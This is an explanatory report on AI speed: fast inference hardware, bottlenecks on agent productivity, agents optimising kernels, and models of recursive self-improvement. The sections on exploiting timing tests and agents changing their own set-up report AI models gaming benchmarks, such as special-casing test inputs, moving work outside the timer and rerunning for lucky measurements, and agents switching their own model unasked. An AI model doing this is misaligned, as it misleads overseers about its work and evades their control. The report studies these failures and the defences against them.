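Another method, speculative decoding, gets more than one token from each reading of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the drafted tokens already exist. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has a 70% chance of passing once the earlier ones have passed, a pass yields about 2.8 tokens on average. If drafting makes each round take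 40% longer, the output comes about twice as fast.

Epoch AI reports gains of up to that size with no increase in cost and no loss of performance. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. The gain is smaller when the small model's predictions are often wrong, for example on unusual code.

The chip company Cerebras makes the memory itself faster. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip and puts 44 GB of memory directly beside its 900,000 cores. Cerebras (2026) gives the total memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. At that rate, the wafer could read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds, so something other than memory bandwidth limits its speed.

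A wafer's drawback is its small memory, which is less than the 80 GB of a single H100. Even the 54 GB model would need two wafers, and a trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter would need at least 23. Cerebras splits the model's layers among the wafers, and each wafer passes its results to the next. A chain of ordinary chips can also hold a large model, but it doesn't speed up an individual token, because the token still has to go through every layer in turn.

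### What fast modes offer and what they cost

OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware for Ultrafast, a service tier for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times the standard tier, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras states that both tiers use the same weights at the same precision. OpenAI launched Ultrafast in August 2026 as a limited preview for selected customers.

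OpenAI and Anthropic also sell more widely available fast modes, which are up to about 2.5 times as fast as their standard services. The table compares all these speeds with the 10 tokens a second that Epoch AI considers close to the pace of human thought. The standard speed of Claude Opus 5 comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode is the speed OpenAI promises large business customers in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

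| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast | about 130 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | 80 to 130 | 8 to 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 75 |

Er (2026) calculates in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that Ultrafast is also 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Er wrote this for Cerebras, but the Claude speeds come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

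The price of speed has fallen. Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, was 2.5 times as fast for up to six times the price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, and Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models, lists the same price for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI charges $60 for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode. Customers who don't need OpenAI's strongest model can pay much less for speed. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $2.40, with a promised speed of more than 100 tokens a second.

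Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work, such as live debugging, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. Fast mode costs more, and when nobody is waiting for the result, the extra money is often better spent on more agents at standard speed.

Ultrafast's pace, 75 times a human's, is within the range of 10 to 100 times that Amodei imagines for his "country of geniuses". The comparison is fair only if a model's token accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought.

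### Why fast tokens do not always mean fast work

A model may need many tokens to work out something a person sees immediately. A programmer might notice at a glance that a line of code uses the wrong variable, while an agent might print the file, write several hundred tokens of reasoning and run a search before noticing it.

On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Writing that many tokens would take between 31 minutes and 5 hours at 54 tokens a second, so the agent could be twice as fast as the person or five times slower. At 750 tokens a second, it would take between 2 and 22 minutes. These estimates are probably too high, because agents read much of their text instead of writing it, and reading is faster. Still, the fivefold lead in tokens at standard speed could easily disappear.

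Developers can also speed up an agent by training it to use fewer tokens. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on an internal test of professional projects while writing 22% fewer tokens. If both models produced tokens at the same speed, Astra would finish writing about 1.3 times as fast. Customers can also reduce token use by choosing a lower effort setting, but Anthropic warns that this may reduce quality on complex tasks.

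Studies that time people on real tasks find smaller gains than token speeds would suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI tools sped up developers by 21% to 56% on isolated tasks, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. These studies time a person and a tool together, so the results include the time the person spends writing instructions and correcting the output, and don't show how long an agent would take alone.

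They may also be out of date. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) point out that most estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from early tools, mainly autocomplete and chatbots. The 19% slowdown, however, came from a trial of agentic tools. The port of Bun is more recent, but its estimated 33-fold speed-up came largely from running many agents at once, and no engineers did the same job for comparison.

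### How waiting limits the gain

Amdahl's law, which limits how much time a team of agents can save, also applies to a single agent that thinks faster. Let f be the fraction of a job's time that goes on thinking, and k the factor by which thinking speeds up. Thinking then takes f/k of the original time, while everything else still takes 1 − f, so the whole job speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

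If 90% of a ten-hour job is thinking and the agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the nine hours of thinking shrink to about 11 minutes. The other hour doesn't shrink, so the agent finishes the job about 8.5 times as fast. If only half the job is thinking, it finishes about twice as fast. Even an agent that thought instantly would be only 10 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

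Cerebras describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as on the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, it was 6.9 times as fast. If the model wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing them took about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions.

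The remaining 12% of the time on the professional tasks, which includes waiting for tools, would then make up about 65% of the shorter run. A further tenfold increase in token speed would make those tasks only about 1.5 times faster. These figures come from a company that sells fast chips, and the split between writing and waiting is only as reliable as the assumption that token speed rose by a constant factor of 14.

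Tools could take up a larger share of the time in other jobs. If an agent writes 500 tokens and then waits 5 seconds for a tool, each step takes about 14 seconds at standard speed and just under 6 seconds on Ultrafast, which is 2.5 times as fast. If the tool is a set of software tests that runs for a minute, the step is only 1.14 times as fast, so the customer pays for Ultrafast but waits almost as long.

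Waiting for people can take longer still. Such waits took up about 80% of the interactive sessions that Wilmers and colleagues studied, so agents that did everything else 50 times as fast would have made those sessions only 1.24 times as fast. Some of those pauses were probably useful, since the person may have been reading the agent's work or doing another job. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to diagnose failures in running systems, but they still decide what to do and whether to deploy a repair.

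### Where work piles up behind fast agents

When agents write code faster, the people who check it have more to do. Developers usually submit their changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. A study by He and colleagues covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

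By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Because part of this increase may have had causes other than AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Even that increase may not be an effect of AI, because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

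The company put no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with an uncertain 12% in older ones.

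The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

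The effect on quality is less clear. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and the available data showed no jump in bug fixes after AI-written pull requests. The human reviews that the company dropped may therefore have been mostly ones that caught little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and an automated review does so only if someone reads it.

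Studies of other projects also suggest that reviewers are under strain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points lower.

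That gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each pull request, so a few very active people may have caused it. The review rate for contributors the study classified as "fleet operators" fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

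Demirer and colleagues followed the effect of AI from writing code to releasing finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people share and manage code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated change after a developer adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

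| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between commits and releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a simple model where both start equally important and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's output would raise the combined output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

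The number of releases is an imperfect measure of useful work, because a release can contain one small correction or a hundred new features, and developers may have put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues checked whether the extra software reached users in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have needed more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could be valuable even with few users.

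### Which waits agents could shorten

Agents could shorten many waits for tools. An agent that needs to search five databases can query all of them at once and wait only for the slowest. After making a small change to a program, it can run only the tests the change might affect, then run the full set at the end. Agents can also rewrite slow tools to run faster. They have less control over an outside service that limits how many requests each customer can make.

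An agent can spend less time waiting for people by collecting its questions and asking them together, or by making a reasonable assumption and continuing while the person decides. A wrong assumption wastes work, but cheap tokens reduce that loss. Agents could also write shorter reports and attach test results that are easy to check.

An organisation can remove a human step, as the company in He and colleagues' study did for many reviews. Whether this is a real gain depends on what the step was for. An automated check may do as well as a reviewer who was looking for simple errors. But if the reviewer was deciding whether the company should make the change, removing the step means that nobody makes that decision.

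Physical processes are usually the hardest to speed up. Human cells in a laboratory typically take about a day to divide, and builders commonly allow concrete 28 days to reach its specified strength. If a biologist spends one day planning an experiment and analysing the results, and the cells take 14 days to grow, an agent that did the planning and analysis 50 times as fast would cut the cycle from 15 days to just over 14. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let its researchers run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of one overnight, but those researchers work on computers, and a round can speed up that much only if the experiments themselves are short.

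Copies can sometimes shorten a series of physical experiments by running them side by side. If a biologist wants to test five changes to a recipe for growing cells, and each test takes two weeks, testing them one after another takes ten weeks. Testing all 32 combinations at once takes two weeks, but the laboratory has to supply and handle 32 cultures. This doesn't work if the result of one experiment determines what the next should be.

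Agents could also reduce the number of experiments by predicting which ones are unpromising and skipping them. In construction, they could find conflicts between plumbing and electrical plans before work starts, and order parts early enough that crews don't wait for them. Crews would still have to lay the foundations before putting up the walls.

Some questions can't be answered without waiting. A medical trial to find out whether a drug helps patients survive for five years has to follow them for five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and agents might find better signs in existing records. But if those records don't show that the sign predicts survival, someone will have to follow patients for years to find out whether it does.

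## Agents that speed up the software they run on

Improving the programs that run a model makes it produce tokens faster, even with the same chips and weights. Engineers used to do this work by hand, and agents now do some of it. In tests, agents have made programs more than 50 times as fast. In large systems that experts had already tuned, the gains can be much smaller, such as a 1% cut in the time Google needed to train its Gemini models.

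### Kernels, schedulers and training code

A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's arithmetic on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Many kernels spend most of their time moving data. Suppose a model applies three simple operations in a row to 1 GB of data. If each operation has its own kernel, each kernel reads 1 GB from memory and writes 1 GB back, and the three take about 1.8 milliseconds on an H100. A single "fused" kernel does all three operations but reads and writes the data only once, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. The result is the same, so the model's abilities don't change.

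Scheduling software decides when and where requests run. Suppose a server handles ten requests together, of which nine need 100 tokens each and one needs 1,000. If the server waits for the longest request to finish before it accepts new ones, it uses only 19% of its capacity. Starting a new request whenever one finishes can raise total output about fivefold, although no single instance writes faster. Most inference software already does this, so an agent would have to find a less obvious improvement.

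Training code feeds data to the chips and divides the calculations among them. Faster training code saves the developer time and compute.

### How an agent searches for faster code

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, searches for better programs by trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person first supplies instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. The system then repeats these steps:

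1. The model reads some of the earlier programs and proposes a change.
2. The system compiles the new version, which means translating it into instructions the chip can run.
3. The evaluator checks that the output is still correct and gives the program a score, such as its running time.
4. The system stores the best correct versions and builds later attempts on them.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety among the stored programs, because a version that is slower now may lead to a faster one later.

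Kernels suit this method because a computer can check and time them without a person. The evaluator typically runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and allows small rounding differences between their outputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran each kernel three times to warm up the chip and then averaged ten timed runs.

People still decide what to speed up and what counts as correct. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people also stepped in when the search stalled, for example by supplying a reference the agents had failed to find.

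### Gains in working systems

AlphaEvolve is an early example of a system that improved the training of the models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large multiplication in Gemini's training, which made the kernel that performs it 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. The comparison was with rules designed by experts, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, so there was probably little waste left to remove.

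A 1% cut saves one day in a 100-day training run. AlphaEvolve saved more of engineers' time, reducing the work of optimising a kernel from weeks to days. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, by up to 32.5%. A new scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which on a fleet of a million chips would equal adding 7,000.

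Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes larger gains for some customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models about four times as fast. Much of the difference from Google's own 1% may come from how well these companies had tuned their code beforehand, which Google DeepMind does not state. Within Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

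Meta also uses kernels written by an agent, in recommendation systems and language models and on several kinds of chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that they ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The top of this range is far above Google's 23%, but PyTorch has to work for many models and chips, so a kernel written for one case has an advantage over it.

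### Results on Anthropic's tests

Progress looks much faster on Anthropic's training-code task, where the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in under a year. In its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic also reports averages of 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6, which came between those two models.

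A 52-fold speed-up means that the starting code spent 98% of its time on work that a better program could avoid. A company training a leading model wouldn't tolerate nearly that much waste, so the score is better evidence of progress between models, which all started from the same code, than of possible gains in real training. The score also doesn't show that a person couldn't achieve a 52-fold speed-up, because Anthropic's human comparison, a 4-fold speed-up in four to eight hours, covers at most a day's work.

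Another of Anthropic's tests asks for a faster kernel. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to about 40 hours of human work, so a person could also make the kernel hundreds of times faster in a week. The model's main advantage may be that it finishes sooner and its operator can run many copies.

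### What happens when the baseline is fair

KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which models try to write kernels that are faster than PyTorch's. With the original baseline and correctness tests, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch's, counting the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. When Zhang and colleagues made the baseline more realistic and the tests stricter, the figure fell to 0.88, so the kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. The other six models they tested scored between 0.47 and 0.80.

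The larger correction was to the baseline. Modern Nvidia chips have special units that multiply tables of numbers much faster but round the numbers slightly. A PyTorch user can turn them on for ordinary 32-bit calculations with one line of code, but the standard test left them off. A model could therefore get a large speed-up just by using them. On problems that combined several operations, turning them on for PyTorch as well cut the speed of GPT-5.5's code from 1.67 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times.

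However, the average of 0.88 understates how useful GPT-5.5 is, because it beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and an engineer could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for combined operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's. This test is closer to how companies run large models, which seldom use 32-bit numbers throughout.

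Each attempt in this study was also a single answer, with no chance to run the code and improve it. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares systems designed specifically to optimise kernels, which averaged about 1.2 to 2.7 times PyTorch's speed on KernelBench's combined operations. One large gain can inflate an arithmetic mean. If nine kernels gain nothing and a tenth becomes 100 times as fast, the mean speed-up is 10.9 times, but if all ten originally took equally long, running them one after another is only 1.11 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues used a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of such outliers.

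Neither of Zhang and colleagues' baselines used PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. The researchers expect the models to look worse against it on the more complex problems. GPT-5.5's correct kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch's in 28% of cases, which could leave less room on a chip for other instances.

### From one kernel to a whole system

Even a real speedup of one kernel has less effect on the whole job when other work takes up most of the time. Suppose a kernel takes 20 seconds of a 100-second job, and an agent makes it twice as fast. The kernel now takes 10 seconds and the job takes 90, so the job is about 11% faster (100 ÷ 90). If the kernel took no time at all, the job would still take 80 seconds and be only 25% faster. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to parts of a program. To make the job twice as fast, the agent would also have to speed up the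 work that takes the other 80 seconds.

The chip also limits the possible speedup. An H100 needs at least 16 milliseconds to read the 54 GB of weights in the earlier example. If the existing software takes 20 milliseconds per token for a lone instance, a perfect kernel could make generation at most 1.25 times as fast. An agent could go further by changing the calculation itself, for instance by rounding the weights, but it would have to check that the model still performed as well.

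Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, around this limit. For each of 235 problems drawn from real AI models, they calculated the shortest possible running time from the amount of arithmetic, the amount of data and the chip's maximum speeds. A score of 0.5 means a kernel is as fast as the baseline, and 1 means it has reached the physical limit. Their own agent had a median score of 0.732. Agents could therefore still improve many of these kernels, but nobody can repeat a 50-fold gain on code already close to the limit.

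### When agents exploit the timing test

An agent can sometimes achieve a low measured time without writing a faster program. GPT-5.5 did this on a KernelBench problem about ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All the test inputs were positive. The model's kernel checked whether the data had the same dimensions as in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged. It passed the correctness check with a reported speed-up of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by running them on other inputs, including negative numbers.

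Other agents exploit the way a test measures time. In some early runs of *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, reported speed-ups exceeded 1,000 times because the test harness reused data between runs. In Anthropic's training-code task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the work there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded flagged runs from the average speed-up of 52 times, and people checked the highest-scoring runs. The average therefore probably does not come from this trick, unless automated checks missed it in other runs.

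Running times also vary by chance, so an agent can get a better result by measuring again without improving the code. In another case from the system card, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. The difference is only 1.4%, but a system that keeps every apparent gain of that size will accumulate changes that don't make the software faster. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the median of repeated runs, which a few unusual timings barely change.

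Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions as attempts to game the test. Better tests can catch many of these. After Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline and added the extra inputs, 453 kernels still appeared to beat PyTorch. Two AI models examined the code, and people reviewed the six kernels that both models had flagged. Only four were cheats. But each kernel came from a single attempt, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that sees which hidden tests it fails could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the fault.

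Testing a kernel inside the software that will use it is more reliable. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel in a complete model-serving system. It measures how long a user waits for the first token and for each later one, and whether the model's answers remain accurate. The timer runs as a separate program that the kernel cannot alter. Moving work to an untimed part of the kernel test no longer helps, because the user still waits for it. Companies could judge claimed speedups in production the same way, by the cost and speed of the whole service.

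### Changes an agent makes to its own set-up

In the cases above, someone asked for a faster program. The operator could test the result before using it and go back to the old version if something broke. AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training in this way, but it did not initiate its own retraining.

An agent with enough access could also change its own model, tools or limits without being asked. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that in tests by the AI lab Irregular, agents replaced the model they ran on without being told to. The new model may be slower than the old one. It may also have different abilities, costs and safeguards, in which case the operator's earlier tests no longer apply to the running agent.

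An operator can benefit from optimisation without giving the agent permission to edit the live inference software. The agent can work on a copy, while a separate program times the result and checks its accuracy. A person or an approved release process then has to install the improvement. This adds a delay, but it is short compared with the weeks that engineers used to spend on a kernel.

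## Whether one speed-up leads to the next

An agent that makes its own software faster can finish the next improvement sooner. If each improvement shortened the wait for the next one by enough, progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In late 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding doesn't settle the harder question of whether such an acceleration can sustain itself.

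### The speed explosion

The oldest version of the argument concerns the speed of computers. The philosopher David Chalmers sets it out in *The Singularity* (2010) and credits it to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Machines as able as the engineers then take over the design work and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the same amount of thinking takes one year, then six months, and so on:

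2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Speed would increase without limit within four years, though in practice the designers would reach a physical limit first. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer one. A mind could become much faster without becoming any cleverer.

The argument works only if every step in a doubling speeds up with the designers, but making chips does not. If manufacturing and installing each generation of chips took six months however fast the designers thought, the doublings would take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and so on, but never less than six months. Ten doublings would take about nine years instead of just under four, and there would be no date by which speed became unlimited.

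Other premises fail for present systems. People still choose most of the goals and check much of the work, and they don't get faster when the agents do. The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, although engineers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If each generation cut training time by 1%, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

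### A growth equation for software

The modern version of the argument keeps the chips fixed and asks whether software alone could keep accelerating. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Its percentage growth rate depends on research effort and on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
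- β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the growth that a given effort achieves by about 29%.

Together they give:

growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

If agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles the research effort, because the chips can run twice as many agents or run them twice as fast. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

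| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 93% | 7.5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 107% | 13.9 years |

The first row is the speed explosion. In the second row, the doublings also add up to a finite time, about 15 years, so the equation predicts unlimited growth by a definite date. But growth speeds up gradually. Even after ten doublings, when software is a thousand times as efficient, the next doubling takes half as long as the first. In the third row, growth never stops but keeps slowing down.

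λ and β need not stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how progress could accelerate in a "growth spurt" and then stall. This could happen when kernels get close to the limits of the chip, or when agents improve only some of the steps in training a model and Amdahl's law caps the gain.

### Estimates of the ratio

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers often call r and can estimate from past progress. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, rising research effort must have just offset rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

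Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown. They also collect other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows the value of r each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
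| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 1.6. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which also leaves both outcomes open.

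More data of the same kind may not settle whether one speed-up leads to the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure how efficiently developers train models. The number of agents that a stock of chips can run depends instead on inference efficiency, which research may improve at a different rate. Compute also grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from having more chips.

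### Waiting for experiments

The main objection to the growth equation is that AI research takes more than thinking. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and to training models that customers never used, and only 10% went to final training runs. If agents had ideas ten times as fast but the company had no more chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

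How long they would wait depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the first, thinking and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra thinking achieved almost nothing without a matching increase in compute. Their data on research compute and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

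In a case between these extremes, research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the thinking but not the number of experiments, so effort rises by only 41%. A λ of 0.6 then has the effect of 0.3, which is less than a β of 0.5, so each doubling takes 115% as long as the last, instead of 93%. But if better software also proportionally reduces the chip time each experiment needs, doubling A doubles both thinking and experiments, and growth accelerates again.

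People who expect an acceleration reply that faster researchers would choose better and smaller experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that they could predict more from small-scale tests, use fewer resources for each test, or look for improvements that need few experiments or none. Some work already needs only small experiments. For example, an agent can test a new kernel in seconds.

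Some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at choosing what to try. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. However, agents would have to choose far better than this to make most experiments unnecessary.

Some ideas work well only at large scale, which is evidence against relying on small experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. A researcher who tested it only on small models might have underrated it. Efficiency has also improved faster for leading models than for small ones, as the table of estimates shows. If that pattern continues, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could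 eventually run out of improvements it was able to test or use.

### How much better models help research

In the growth equation, better software is a way to run more agents. It can also make each agent more capable, which may help research more than running more agents would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the two effects and treats greater capability as a reduction in the share of research tasks that only people can do.

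Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the effect of capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI models. On past trends, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r equals 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, an increase of about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Assuming AI made no difference in early 2025, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by just under 50% instead of 100%. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining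 acceleration, although they seem to be strengthening.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period when models improved a great deal, so the latest models may have a larger effect. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

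Anthropic's staff later gave higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled between those models, and they were less than about 4.5 points apart, the feedback would be above the threshold. But the estimates came from informal polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

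### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR measured the pace of progress more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It reviewed the scores of unreleased models, along with training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

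Earlier estimates were lower. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained doubling of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who see only released models could easily miss the change. Ramez Naam, for example, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

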